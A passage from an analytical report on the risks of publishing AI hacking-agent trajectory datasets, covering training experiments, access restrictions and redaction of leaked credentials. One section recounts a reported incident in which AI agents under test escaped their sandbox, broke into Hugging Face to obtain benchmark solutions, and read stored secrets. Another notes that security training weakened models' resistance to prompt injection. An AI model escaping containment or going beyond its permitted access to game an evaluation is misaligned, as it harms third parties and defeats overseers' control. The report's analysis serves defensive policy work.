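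Both trained models also slightly outperformed DeepSeek-V3, which solved 30.3% of the test challenges by itself. DeepSeek-V3 is much larger and produced all of the Cyber-Zero sessions and many of the CTF-Dojo ones. The trained models probably did better because the researchers had given DeepSeek-V3 hints from walkthroughs and discarded its failures, so the remaining sessions contain solutions that it would seldom have found alone. A publisher therefore can't judge a dataset only by the ability of the model that produced it. This somewhat weakens the argument that logs from older models are safe because everyone can now run an equally good model.

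These scores are now mostly of historical interest because newer open-weight models are much more capable without any such training. Whether the gains would carry over to those models is less clear. In the Cyber-Zero experiment, an older 32-billion-parameter model started at 23.2% and gained only 4.6 points, while the newer model, which was the same size and started with nearly the same score, gained 11.4 points from the same sessions.

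### When copying experts did not help

Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Pentest-R1*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on more than 500 public walkthroughs of practice machines. They split each walkthrough into steps, each containing a thought, a command and its result. Walkthroughs rarely record what the expert was thinking, so another language model wrote plausible thoughts and people checked them.

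The group compared two ways of using this material. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated the expert's next step. In reinforcement learning on the walkthroughs, the model proposed several next steps, and training favored those closest to the expert's. In a further stage, the model practiced on live CTF challenges. In the results below, a task counts as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of three tries.

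| Training | AutoPenBench (33 penetration-testing tasks) | Cybench (40 challenges) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| Imitation of the walkthroughs | 1 | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning on the walkthroughs | 3 | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning on live challenges | 3 | 4 |
| Both kinds of reinforcement learning | 8 | 6 |

Training the model to imitate the walkthroughs produced no gain, and it completed fewer intermediate steps than before. The walkthroughs did help when the model learned from them by reinforcement. Adding them to practice on live challenges raised the number of tasks solved from 3 to 8 in one comparison and from 4 to 6 in another. These differences are small enough that luck may account for part of them.

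The full system in this experiment did not include imitation, according to the table in which Kong and colleagues list its components. It scored 24.2% on AutoPenBench, and the versions with only one kind of reinforcement learning scored 9.1%. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that imitation becomes useful once reinforcement learning follows. Mayoral-Vilches describes it differently in his paper on the CAI Dataset, where he calls imitation "a load-bearing prerequisite" and writes that the score falls from 24.2% to 9.1% without it.

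It is unclear why imitation failed here after working for Zhuo's group. Mayoral-Vilches suspects the format, because separating thoughts from commands may not match how the model normally calls its tools. The content may also be responsible, since walkthroughs tend to leave out failed attempts. The failure is atypical, though. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) calls it a "consistent finding" that small models trained on such data can match much larger general ones. In one of its examples, a 32-billion-parameter model completed 72.7% of AutoPenBench after training on 1,000 walkthroughs, more than twice its score before training.

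### A small model that learned one task

The best evidence that imitation and reinforcement learning work well together comes from a narrower experiment. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) tested how close a model small enough for a home computer could come to a leading commercial one at gaining administrator rights on a Linux machine from an ordinary user's account. The 4-billion-parameter model first imitated 2,000 successful sessions by a stronger open-weight model, then practiced on randomly generated machines through reinforcement learning.

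The test had 12 scenarios, which each model attempted ten times. The small model succeeded in 40.8% of runs before training, 79.2% after learning to imitate the recorded sessions, and 93.3% after reinforcement learning. Imitation supplied nearly three-quarters of the total gain. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in every run. Mayoral-Vilches gives 95.8% for the small model, which does not match the current version of the paper and probably comes from an earlier one.

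All of the trained model's failures came from one scenario, which involved a type of weakness the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data. The model succeeded in only two of ten runs there, although it had learned to handle new examples of familiar weaknesses. This suggests that the variety of a dataset matters as much as its size. If so, a collection from thousands of users working on all kinds of systems might teach a model more than an equally large one from a few practice machines.

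Training also made the model less dependent on careful instructions. When Normann and colleagues cut the instructions to a minimum, the untrained model's success rate fell from 42.1% to 21.7%. The fully trained model's rate stayed between 88.3% and 91.7% across three versions of the instructions. This supports the worry that one skilled person could train a model for many unskilled people, because they would not need to know what to ask for.

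However, other open-weight models could already do everything the trained model did. Gemma 4 31B, which is larger but still runs on a powerful home computer, succeeded in 80.8% of runs with no training from the team, including all ten in the scenario that the small model failed. The open-weight model that produced the training sessions succeeded in 99.2%. The small model's advantages are that a success costs about a fifth of a cent, compared with about 18 cents for Claude Opus 4.7, and that no outside company sees the session. These advantages are useful to both defenders and criminals.

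The group also compared different versions of the training sessions, using imitation alone and a separate set of practice machines. Models trained on sessions that included the stronger model's full written reasoning succeeded 73.2% of the time, compared with 56.4% for models trained without it. A publisher that released only commands and output would therefore withhold some of the training value, though probably not most of it.

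### Improvement without outside data

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, a team led from Princeton University, studied what an attacker could achieve with a small budget and no expert data or stronger model to copy (*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, 2025). They started with a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model that solved 58% of 36 high-school-level challenges on a single try. With eight hours on one data-center graphics processor, which cost less than $36, they raised its success rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%.

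The most effective method was to have the model rewrite its own instructions after each failed attempt and try again, without any training. The comparison with the original agent favors this method, because the improved agent had several attempts at each challenge and the original had one. Training the model on 33 sessions in which it had solved other challenges also helped, and the trained model consistently outperformed the original on the test challenges. However, longer training made its solutions less varied and reduced the benefit of repeated attempts.

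Both sides of the publication debate can cite this experiment. Those who favor release can argue that withholding trajectories protects little, since a misuser can have an agent produce new ones. Those who favor withholding can reply that if 33 sessions from a mediocre hacker make a measurable difference, thousands from better hackers could make a much larger one, and the computing would cost too little to deter anybody.

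Which reply is stronger depends on what the misuser's model can already do, because a model that never succeeds has no successes of its own to learn from. The Princeton team's model already solved more than half of the challenges in a single try, but the untrained model in the Cyber-Zero experiment solved only two of Cybench's 40. Normann and colleagues similarly note that reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that occasionally succeeds. Other people's trajectories should therefore matter most on tasks that the misuser's model never completes. Long attacks on company networks are an example, because open-weight models make progress on them but have not been shown to finish them. Logs of successful attacks would give a misuser examples that $36 of self-improvement probably could not produce.

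### Larger collections in 2026

More recent projects have generated much more training data. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) describes training three open-weight models, the largest with 122 billion parameters, on 164,269 recorded sessions. About 136,000 of these come from advanced security and hardware exercises. The collection is 17 times the size of Cyber-Zero's and almost matches the largest sample Alias Robotics licenses. A well-equipped team can evidently produce that many sessions in practice environments without recording any customers.

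Smaller collections have become cheap. *CyberForge* (2026) automatically planted vulnerabilities in existing software, recorded models working on the resulting tasks, and trained other models with up to 31 billion parameters on the successful sessions. It estimates the cost at about $1,000, or about a dollar for each of 1,034 practice tasks.

Projects like these lower the marginal risk of releasing another set of sessions that models recorded on practice machines. They provide much less evidence about logs in which a skilled person directs an agent on a live network, because Zhuo's, Kong's and Normann's groups all relied on practice targets or written accounts of them. Mayoral-Vilches reports no comparable test of his operator logs, so his claim that expert trajectories are the bottleneck is still a prediction.

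Normann's experiment offers some indirect support for the value of operator logs as training data. When the stronger model could see the solution in advance, it succeeded more often and in fewer steps, but the small model learned less from those sessions. With full reasoning included, the small model's success rate was 65.2% after training on them and 73.2% after training on sessions in which the stronger model had to search. If sessions teach more when they record genuine searching, operator logs should be valuable, since they contain a lot of it. However, the small model learned from another AI model and needed no human expert.

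### Weaker safeguards after training

Training on security material can make a model easier to manipulate. In *CyberLLMInstruct*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) trained seven open-weight models on 54,928 pairs of instructions and responses about hacking and defense, some of them deliberately malicious. They tested each model with automated attacks in ten categories and found that every model had become less secure in every category.

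One of the largest declines was in resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text that a model reads. The score of Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, fell from 0.95 to 0.15, even though its accuracy on a quiz of 80 security questions rose from 81% to 92.5%.

This loss is probably worse for defenders than for criminals. A criminal may welcome weaker refusals, but a professional tester points the agent at machines that may contain text from an attacker. If the agent obeys instructions in that text, it could leak the client's passwords or damage the client's systems. Publishers who count better defensive models as a benefit of releasing data should weigh that benefit against the work of making those models safe to use.

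The experiment provides limited evidence about trajectories because its training data consisted of single questions and answers, not records of an agent's actions. ElZemity and colleagues also did not train a comparison model on harmless text, so part of the decline may come from further training of any kind. They say they can't determine from their results how much the malicious examples contributed.

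Mayoral-Vilches cites the drop from 0.95 to 0.15 as a weakness of synthetic training data "relative to real-operator data". The experiment included no logs from operators, so it does not support that comparison. He counts more than a third of the prompts in the CAI Dataset as offensive, so training on it might well have a similar effect. He accepts that security training requires explicit measures to limit the damage.

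### Dependence on one harness

Some of what a model learns from trajectories is specific to the harness that recorded them. Every harness has its own tool names and its own format for using tools, and a model can learn to reproduce these without learning much about when a tool is useful. Its score then rises in that harness and falls in others.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, tested models with and without trajectory training in 16 environments, including online shopping, databases and household tasks. They renamed the available tools but kept the tasks and the tools' behavior and written descriptions the same. Most models without trajectory training adapted well, but many of the trained ones did not. In the shopping environment, one trained model's score fell from 61.2 to 4.4 when the new names were synonyms of the old ones and to 3.1 when they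 were meaningless symbols. Trained models sometimes kept trying to use the old names.

Renaming the tools can even make a trained model score lower than an untrained one. On the household tasks, training raised the score of one 14-billion-parameter model from 50.5 to 55. With renamed tools, the trained version averaged 40 and the untrained version 47. This was not the usual result. Gu and colleagues report that trained models often stayed ahead of untrained ones despite the drop, and they conclude that training teaches some real skill along with the shortcuts.

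None of these environments involved hacking, but the problem probably affects hacking models too. Zhuo's group recorded or simulated its sessions in the format of the harness it later used for testing. In the Cyber-Zero experiment, one 7-billion-parameter model solved no challenges before training and 16.7% afterward. The initial score of zero suggests that the model could not operate the harness properly, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the format. The *CyberForge* models took a harder test, in a different environment from the one where their training data was recorded, and kept "some gains".

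Mayoral-Vilches warns his customers about this risk. He argues that it is smaller for the CAI Dataset because the recent logs come from several harnesses, and he recommends testing any trained model with altered tool names. This is sensible advice, but he gives no results from such a test.

A model's dependence on one harness offers little protection against misuse, because anyone can download the CAI harness and run the model where it performs best. A security company that wants to add the model to its existing tools would have more trouble. Publishers who test their own data should therefore use both the original harness, to measure what an attacker could do with the model, and an unfamiliar one, to measure how much general skill the model has gained.

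### What a captured flag leaves out

Nearly all of these results come from CTF challenges or similar exercises, which differ from real intrusions in ways that can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Unlike an intruder, a CTF player knows that the target has a weakness and that finding the flag proves success. Every machine in Normann's test was vulnerable, so the group could not measure how often its model would report a weakness that did not exist, or whether it would stop at a sensible point on a machine with none.

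Exercises are also short, while an attack on a company can involve many machines and last for days. According to *Staying on the Attack Path*, a model working only from what is stored in its parameters is still unreliable in such attacks, because a minor detail from an early step may become important much later. A harness that keeps good notes could help more than further training. That benefit can easily fail to show up in CTF scores, as happened with the Stanford group's ARTEMIS harness.

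CTF results can also understate the value of training data, because many exercises let the attacker retry without penalty. Wei and colleagues distinguish between targets that an attacker can reset and targets that retain the effects of earlier attempts. Someone analyzing a copy of a program can always start again. A login page may lock the account after a few wrong guesses, and repeated attempts on a company's network may alert its staff. Attackers facing targets they can't reset have to improve their agent before the attack and then succeed on the first try.

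In the Princeton experiment, retrying after a failure took less computing than any other substitute for outside data, but retrying is often impossible on a live network. The researchers found that preparing an agent in advance takes more computing, since the attacker has to build a practice set, then train and test repeatedly. A ready-made collection of good trajectories would save much of that effort, so it could be more useful to someone planning a real intrusion than to someone who wants a higher CTF score.

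## Whether restricted access keeps misusers out

A ready-made collection of hacking trajectories could save an attacker much of the work of training a model, so a publisher may want to give it only to people it has approved. Mayoral-Vilches claims only that this policy makes casual misuse harder. Whether it does depends on what the publisher checks before handing over a copy and what it can do afterward.

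### Four forms of restriction

The lightest restriction is a click-through agreement, a page of terms that a visitor accepts before downloading. Sites that host datasets, such as Hugging Face, also let a publisher approve each request by hand. A company can go further and sign a contract with every customer. The strictest arrangement keeps the data on the publisher's machines and lets outsiders work with it there, much as some national statistics offices do with confidential records.

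| Form | Whom the publisher checks | What the publisher can log | What happens after a copy leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click-through agreement | Usually nobody | At most an account name, an email address and the time of the download | The terms still apply, but the publisher can't see whether anyone obeys them |
| Manual approval on a hosting site | The person who asks, often from a short form | Requests, approvals and downloads | The publisher can block further downloads but can't delete the copy |
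| Contract with a customer | The customer, as thoroughly as the seller chooses | The customer's legal identity and the data it received | The seller can sue if it learns of a breach |
| Use only inside the publisher's systems | Everyone with an account | Every search and training run | The data stays put unless someone steals it, but results and trained models may leave |

Manual approval is only as reliable as the information on the form. A university email address is some evidence of an applicant's identity but very little evidence of their intent. A contract also gives the seller a legal entity to sue. The risk of a lawsuit matters a great deal to a security firm with assets and a reputation, but hardly at all to a company that a criminal registered last month.

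### Whom each form would stop

Misusers differ mainly in how much effort they will make. A casual misuser is curious or opportunistic and gives up quickly. A determined one, such as a member of a ransomware gang, will spend weeks and some money, and will lie on an application form. A state-backed group can also set up a convincing company, recruit an employee of a real customer, or break into wherever the data is stored.

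| Form | Casual misuser | Determined misuser | State-backed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click-through agreement | Stops a few who don't want to leave a name | Stops almost nobody | Stops nobody |
| Manual approval | Stops most | Stops those who can't invent a believable background | Stops almost nobody |
| Contract with a customer | Stops nearly all | Stops many who need to stay anonymous | A front company could sign |
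| Use only inside the publisher's systems | Stops nearly all | Limits what they can take and gives the publisher a chance to notice | Forces the group to break in or recruit an insider |

These are judgments about incentives. Alias Robotics does not publish how many people have asked for its logs or how many requests it has refused, and Mayoral-Vilches offers no evidence for his claim beyond its plausibility.

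Restricted access keeps out casual misusers almost by definition, because a casual misuser is someone who gives up when something takes effort, and even a short form takes some effort. A more useful question is how much harm these people would have done with the data.

Anyone who can search a text file could look in the logs for a particular bank or a password that still works. Restricting access prevents most of this, so it protects the organizations that appear in the logs.

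Training a model is harder. The CAI Dataset takes up 18 terabytes, and few people who would give up at a registration form are going to download it, clean it and rent the hardware to train on it. AI coding agents can now do much of that work, so the number of people capable of it is probably growing. But such logs could still help a casual misuser mainly if somebody else trains a model on them and shares it. The restriction protects against that only if it stops the person who trains the model, who is likely to be determined.

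### The cost of going around

A restriction adds no more to the cost of misuse than the cheapest way around it. Suppose getting through an approval process would cost a criminal $5,000 in time and false paperwork, but the criminal could produce equally good training data for $1,000. The criminal would produce the data, so the restriction would add only $1,000 to the cost of misuse.

Sessions that models record on practice machines may really cost about that little to reproduce, judging by CyberForge's estimate of its own costs. But nobody can cheaply reproduce thousands of sessions in which experienced people direct agents on live networks, so restricting access to those logs could cost a misuser much more, as long as the restriction holds.

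Restricted access also makes the data harder for honest applicants to get. A small charity may have nobody who can negotiate a license, and a student may have no institution to vouch for them. If they give up, the publisher loses some of the defensive benefit without stopping any misuse.

Better evidence would not be hard to collect. A publisher could report how many people applied for access, how many it turned away and why. It could also pay testers to apply under invented identities, and it could publish the share who were given access. Security companies already sell this kind of test for office buildings, with a tester trying to talk their way past the front desk.

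### Leaks, resale and approval by payment

Even a careful approval process only covers the people who apply, and a single leaked copy is enough to make the restriction pointless. Suppose each customer has a 1% chance per year of letting its copy escape through theft, carelessness or resale. With 10 customers, the chance of at least one leak over five years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With 50 customers, it is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%. A company that earns money from each license has a reason to keep adding customers.

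The seller has little legal recourse once a copy leaks. It can sue the customer that leaked the data, but a stranger who finds the copy isn't bound by the contract. A customer can also go bankrupt or change owners, and the new owner may not care much about keeping the old promises. Removing the material at its source doesn't help much either, since copies of the hacking tool CyberStrikeAI survived its removal.

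Publishers can make leaks easier to trace by adding a few invented sessions to each customer's copy, different for every customer. This should discourage customers from deliberately reselling the data, but it won't deter a thief who doesn't care which customer gets blamed.

Alias Robotics' public terms do not include background checks, and charging for access is a poor substitute. A price deters casual misusers, and a bank transfer leaves a record. But a ransomware gang may have more money than the hospitals it attacks, so it may be able to afford access that the hospitals cannot.

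The company's three sample sizes could be more useful than its price for keeping misusers out. It could supply the largest sample only to customers that have used a smaller one responsibly and let someone verify that they did.

### Models as a route around the restriction

Someone who can't get the logs may be able to pay for a model trained on them. Alias Robotics trains all five models in its alias series on the dataset by default, and tells customers that they get its value "baked into the weights". If that is accurate, restricting the logs limits access to only one of two products that provide the same skill. The company has not published a comparison of its models with and without the dataset, so how much skill the dataset adds is unknown.

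Selling a model instead of the logs reduces one danger, because a buyer can't search a model for the name of a bank as easily as they could search the logs. Language models do sometimes reproduce passages of their training text, though, and those might include a password. Selling a model does much less to stop misusers from learning to hack, because buyers are paying for the model's hacking skill.

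Alias Robotics can watch for misuse and close accounts when customers send requests to its servers. It also lets customers run the model on isolated networks, where it can do neither. Those customers have good reasons for choosing isolation, but a dishonest customer could give the same ones.

A buyer can also record the model working on practice targets, as Zhuo and colleagues did with other developers' models, and use the recordings to train a different model that the seller doesn't control. The recordings would lack the human corrections in the original logs but might keep much of the technique.

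A licensed customer that buys 200,000 sessions could also train a model on them and post it online without releasing any logs. A license meant to prevent misuse should therefore cover models trained on the data as well as copies of the data. It could forbid customers to release a model's parameters, or require them to test what the model can do before they sell it.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a benchmark called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, led the project that built the benchmark, with partners at three other institutions, according to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026). ExploitGym measures whether agents can turn known software flaws into working exploits, which helps defenders judge how serious a flaw is. There is good reason to keep the solutions to its tasks private, because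 a solution may itself be a working exploit and a model that has seen the solutions can pass without any skill.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, without the usual safeguards against hacking. They escaped from a test environment that should have kept them off the open internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions, and broke in to get them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answer keys.

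The agents opened five customer datasets and no other customer content, according to the excerpt from Hugging Face's timeline in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The datasets' names and files suggested that they held challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and CyberGym, an earlier benchmark with some of the same creators. In its technical report, OpenAI lists two private CyberGym files, of 16 and 731 megabytes, among the things its agents took. The agents also downloaded four of Hugging Face's own private code repositories and obtained passwords and keys for several of its systems.

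A private dataset on Hugging Face is open only to its owner and the people the owner adds. This is stricter than approving requests from strangers, but the intruders got past it without requesting access. Even perfect vetting of applicants would not have protected the benchmark's files.

Some of the stolen material then became public. The agents stored files on public Hugging Face pages, encrypting many of them but leaving others readable. *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, describes two of these pages, which were open to anyone during the attack. The company's automated tools had cataloged 544 files there and retrieved 510. One set of files was the record of an earlier security evaluation by an AI agent, including the agent's private notes and the raw transcript of its session.

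The breach put a private trajectory online without anyone deciding to publish it. HiddenLayer found it through routine monitoring, which suggests other people could have found it too. Hugging Face has since closed off access, but it can't recall copies outsiders made in the meantime.

A publisher that relies on a host to restrict access also relies on approved users to keep their credentials private. OpenAI reports that one agent found 14 users' access credentials in a public dataset. If any of those users had approval to open a restricted collection, anyone who found their credential might have been able to open it too. Using a leaked credential takes no special skill, so even casual misusers could get in this way.

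The rest of the attack was far beyond their abilities, because it depended on flaws that nobody had previously reported and on one model that OpenAI never meant to release. A single case also can't show how often hosts lose restricted data. But open-weight models have been only months behind closed ones at hacking, so publishers should expect more people to be capable of such an attack by the time their data is a year or two old.

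Storing sensitive data on publishers' own servers is not a good alternative, because a university research group is unlikely to guard a server better than Hugging Face or OpenAI. The agents also took over a system belonging to the CyberGym project and used it as a base for the attack. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the system's owner had left it open for anyone on the internet to run code. OpenAI did not protect its own network much better. Its agents read 956 stored secrets on the company's internal systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

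An easier precaution is to encrypt a collection before uploading it and store the key elsewhere, so that a thief who breaks into the host gets files they can't read. The publisher would have to send the key to each approved user, and the host could no longer display previews of the data. These drawbacks seem worth accepting for trajectories that contain clients' names or passwords.

### Vetted access to models

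AI companies have a similar problem with models that are good at hacking, but they can solve it without giving anyone a copy of the model. The limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber was one example. By July 2026, OpenAI was inviting defenders to apply to its Trusted Access for Cyber program.

Anthropic expanded its own version, the Cyber Verification Program, on October 6. Organizations and security teams apply for one of three levels, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Defense Access covers work such as investigating break-ins and analyzing malicious software. Red Team Access adds authorized penetration tests. Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards and goes only to a few organizations with permission to test safety systems.

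Anthropic tested the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 with 50 hacking tasks. The safeguards blocked all 50 on the first prompt for a user with no approval, and 46 for a user with Defense Access. They blocked none for a user with Red Team Access, and the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards.

This is better evidence than anyone has published for a restricted dataset, but it measures only the software, not how well Anthropic checks applicants. A criminal who obtained Red Team Access under false pretenses would have met no technical obstacle on those 50 tasks, so nearly all the protection at that level comes from the check beforehand and monitoring afterward.

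A model's host can monitor how people use it and revoke their access, which a dataset's publisher cannot do. A provider can notice when an approved tester starts attacking strangers and close the account that day. After the July breach, OpenAI shut down the research model responsible, removed copies from their usual locations and put the parameters in restricted storage. Hugging Face had no comparable way to deal with the stolen files.

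A provider that can monitor its models may still fail to act in time. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to suspicious network activity, which they traced to agents working on ExploitGym. The staff on call advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced it. These were internal tests rather than customer accounts, but they suggest that a provider can miss serious misuse even on its own machines.

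Restrictions on models can also hurt the people they are supposed to help. Hugging Face's investigators tried to use leading commercial models to analyze an attack on the company, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The investigators instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which they ran on the company's own hardware (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models hurts defenders.

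Hugging Face drew the narrower lesson that defenders should have a capable model ready on their own machines before an emergency, and stressed that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. OpenAI added the company to its trusted-access program after the attack. Vetting takes time, which is a serious drawback for a defender during a break-in but less of one for someone requesting a training dataset, because training a model is rarely so urgent.

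Vetted access can still deliver large benefits. Anthropic credits Project Glasswing, an earlier program for selected partners, with finding at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. Anthropic runs the program, and the partners were not a random sample of defenders, but the result is still evidence that defenders can benefit from a powerful tool without everyone having access to it.

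### Supervised use and isolated networks

A publisher of trajectories can't easily copy these programs. Customers who download a dataset train models on their own machines, so the publisher learns nothing about the training. Ending a customer's license only stops further deliveries.

The nearest equivalent would be to keep the logs on the publisher's machines, let approved customers train models there, and host the finished models there as well, because a customer who downloaded a model would also get the hacking skills it had learned. Many universities and security firms could probably work this way, although they would have to trust the publisher with their own projects.

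It would not suit organizations on isolated networks, whose needs are Mayoral-Vilches's best reason for licensing the logs. A seller can't supervise these customers, so it has to rely almost entirely on checking them in advance.

Many of these organizations are easy to check, since a criminal would find it much harder to impersonate a defense ministry or a national grid operator than a small security consultancy. Alias Robotics could reserve downloads for such organizations and offer everyone else supervised use. That policy would fit its own argument better than supplying copies to any customer it accepts.

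## What redaction removes and what it leaves

Even an honest customer can lose its copy of a dataset, so restricted access only partly protects the people and organizations in hacking logs. Redaction can protect them better, because a stolen file can't expose a password that is no longer in it. Mayoral-Vilches claims that redaction "prevents the obvious leaks", but whether it does depends on what is removed and who saw the logs before redaction.

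### Deleting and replacing

An editor can delete a sensitive item or put something in its place. Here is an invented line from a log, followed by two redacted versions:

- **Original:** On the training server, the old password "Maple2025" failed and the new one, "Maple2026", worked.
- **Placeholders:** On the training server, the old password [SECRET 1] failed and the new one, [SECRET 2], worked.
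- **Realistic synthetic values:** On the training server, the old password "Cedar2030" failed and the new one, "Cedar2031", worked.

Both redacted versions hide the real passwords. The version with placeholders shows which password worked, but not that its owner had only changed the year. The version with synthetic values keeps that clue because someone invented the values as a pair. A program that swapped each password for a random string would remove it. The clue could help a model learn to guess passwords, so the synthetic version is both more useful for training and more dangerous.

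The main methods differ in how much they leave for a model to learn from:

| Method | What remains in the log | Likely cost in training value |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A gap | High if later steps use the missing item, since a model may learn to write incomplete commands |
| Placeholder | A label such as [SECRET 1] | Moderate, because the item's format disappears and a model may copy the label into its own commands |
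| Realistic synthetic value | A plausible fake | Low if the fakes stay consistent through the whole log |
| Reserved documentation address | A network address set aside for use in examples, which leads to no real machine | Low, although a model may learn to expect targets at those few addresses |
| Hash | A string of fixed length that a formula computes from the original | High, because a reader can see that two items match but not what they look like |

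A hash hides a long random key well but a short password or a network address poorly, because someone can hash likely guesses and compare the results.

These costs are estimates. Mayoral-Vilches does not test how much his recommended redaction changes what a model learns from the CAI Dataset.

### Secrets in the CAI logs

Mayoral-Vilches scanned every log in the collection. He found real-looking credentials in 1,059 sessions (0.46%) and the names of production infrastructure, such as internal servers and online storage, in 1,758 (0.76%). Some sessions may contain both.

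Users supply most of this material themselves. Typically, someone pastes a whole block of settings, including the keys to their paid AI services, and tells the agent to continue from a failed run. The agent then uses a key in its next action. Bug-bounty hunters paste a line containing their public handle, which many bounty programs require in each web request. Others paste web requests they have captured, including the token that proves they are logged in. An agent can also pick up a key from the code of a web page it reads, and the key's owner may never have heard of CAI.

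Login tokens appear in 572 sessions, more than half of the sessions that contain credentials. These tokens often expire within hours or days, so many were probably useless before any customer saw them. An expired token can still reveal a name or email address. Keys to AI services, however, usually work until somebody cancels them. The scan found 232 different OpenAI project keys, from sessions under 112 usernames. Mayoral-Vilches does not report testing any of the keys, which would have meant using other people's accounts.

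The scan uses pattern matching, which finds standard keys easily because each provider's keys start with the same few characters and have a predictable length. A further filter discards obvious fakes such as "1234567890", which reduced the count from 1,174 sessions to 1,059. Pattern matching can miss server names and passwords that people made up, because both can look like ordinary words. Context is even harder to detect, since a prompt that mentions "the only hospital on the island" identifies the target without containing a secret in a standard format.

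The credential count is therefore probably too low. It also covers only prompts, so it may miss passwords that an agent stole during a break-in if they appear only in a command's output.

The infrastructure count also overstates how much the data reveals about real companies. Internal server names produced 213,463 matches, but Mayoral-Vilches attributes many of these to standard names that common software assigns automatically and to CTF practice machines, neither of which identifies a real company. The names of online storage areas are better evidence. He found 59 of them in 68 sessions, mostly belonging to software, finance and health care companies.

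Redaction also has to catch every copy of a secret, because one missed copy leaves it exposed. A single GitHub access token appears 1,023 times in three sessions by the same user.

### Redaction by the recipient

Mayoral-Vilches recommends a recipe that strips service keys, login tokens, email addresses, public network addresses and CTF flags. On its product page, Alias Robotics says the recipe covers credentials, pasted infrastructure and flags, and is "applied consumer-side", meaning after delivery.

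The paper supports this reading by describing the leaks as "reproducible from the released slices", meaning the samples that customers license. A customer could hardly reproduce them unless the secrets were still in the files. If the samples resemble the whole collection, the 1,000-session sample contains about 5 sessions with credentials and the 200,000-session sample contains about 920.

For the owner of a key, the leak has already happened when the customer opens the file. Even a customer that redacts its working copy within the hour may keep the original in a backup, where a thief could find it, and other customers may skip the redaction recipe. Redaction prevents leaks only in the narrow sense that a customer who follows the recipe is less likely to train a model that repeats somebody's password.

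Before delivery, Alias Robotics drops the fields that link a session to a user. The text of a prompt can still contain a bug-bounty hunter's handle or the name of a server that reveals where the user works. Neither description of the redaction recipe mentions people's names or the ordinary web addresses of organizations that users discussed or attacked.

The recipe may even disclose some of what it is supposed to hide. Mayoral-Vilches keeps the names of the storage areas out of his paper and says that restricted access lets customers match them "by exact identifier". A filter that looks for exact names has to contain them, so customers may receive a list of the names that most need protection. He is less careful with other organizations, and prints the web domains of several banks, health care organizations and government bodies as examples of what the logs contain.

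Alias Robotics has some good reasons to leave redaction to the customer, since one customer may want placeholders, another may want synthetic values, and a researcher who studies how people leak secrets needs the originals. But it could keep the originals itself and deliver redacted copies by default. It already scanned every log for the survey, so it could have replaced the matches at the same time.

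Filtering by the publisher would not be perfect either. A filter that cleaned 99% of the 1,059 sessions would leave about ten uncleaned, so customers should still run their own check before training.

The company could also warn the keys' owners, who can usually cancel a key in minutes. The survey records which usernames the keys appeared under. Mayoral-Vilches does not mention contacting anyone. A warning would be less useful to a company whose server names have leaked, because renaming servers is slow and disruptive.

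### Secrets and technique

A bank's password could help someone break into that bank, but a model learns almost nothing from it about breaking into another one. The model learns from what the agent did when a login failed, which clue it followed and how it checked the result. Even perfect redaction leaves all of that in place, so it protects the people in the logs but does very little to protect future victims of a model trained on those logs.

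Attacks have recognizable patterns that don't depend on who the target is, though recognizing an attack is easier than carrying one out. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* trained detectors on recorded agent sessions, some of which contained attacks. One detector used only 86 numbers per session, mostly counts and rates of events such as opening files or making network connections, and no passwords, server names or addresses. Given one successful attack and one other session, it rated the attack as more suspicious about 85% of the time, even for families of attack missing from its training data.

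CTF flags are a partial exception, because a flag is both a secret and proof that an attempt succeeded. Mayoral-Vilches counts 20.8 million mentions of "flag" in the prompts and lists them as material for rewarding successful attempts in training, but his own recipe removes the flags. A customer who deleted them would find it harder to tell which sessions had succeeded. Replacing them with a placeholder such as [FLAG CAPTURED] would avoid this.

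A publisher could try to redact the technique itself by cutting the agent's reasoning, its failed attempts or the user's corrections. In Normann and colleagues' experiment on Linux machines, sessions without the written reasoning were less instructive but still useful for training. Cutting more would reduce the danger but also remove what a defender wants from the data. A publisher who wants to cut the logs until a model can learn nothing about hacking from them might as well release statistics instead.

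### How other projects handled sensitive material

The kernel-level study uses fake credentials and reserved addresses, and an automatic check rejects any planted attack that refers to anything else. This is safer than cleaning logs afterward because there is no real password for a filter to miss. But the method works only for staged sessions, so it cannot replace logs of real engagements.

The study also defends its planned release with a separate argument about attack techniques. It concedes that the collection "documents realistic attack patterns" but argues that those attacks are already public and that defenders lack matched examples of harmful and harmless sessions. Other publishers should also address technique separately, because fake credentials do not resolve the concern that people could learn attack techniques from the data.

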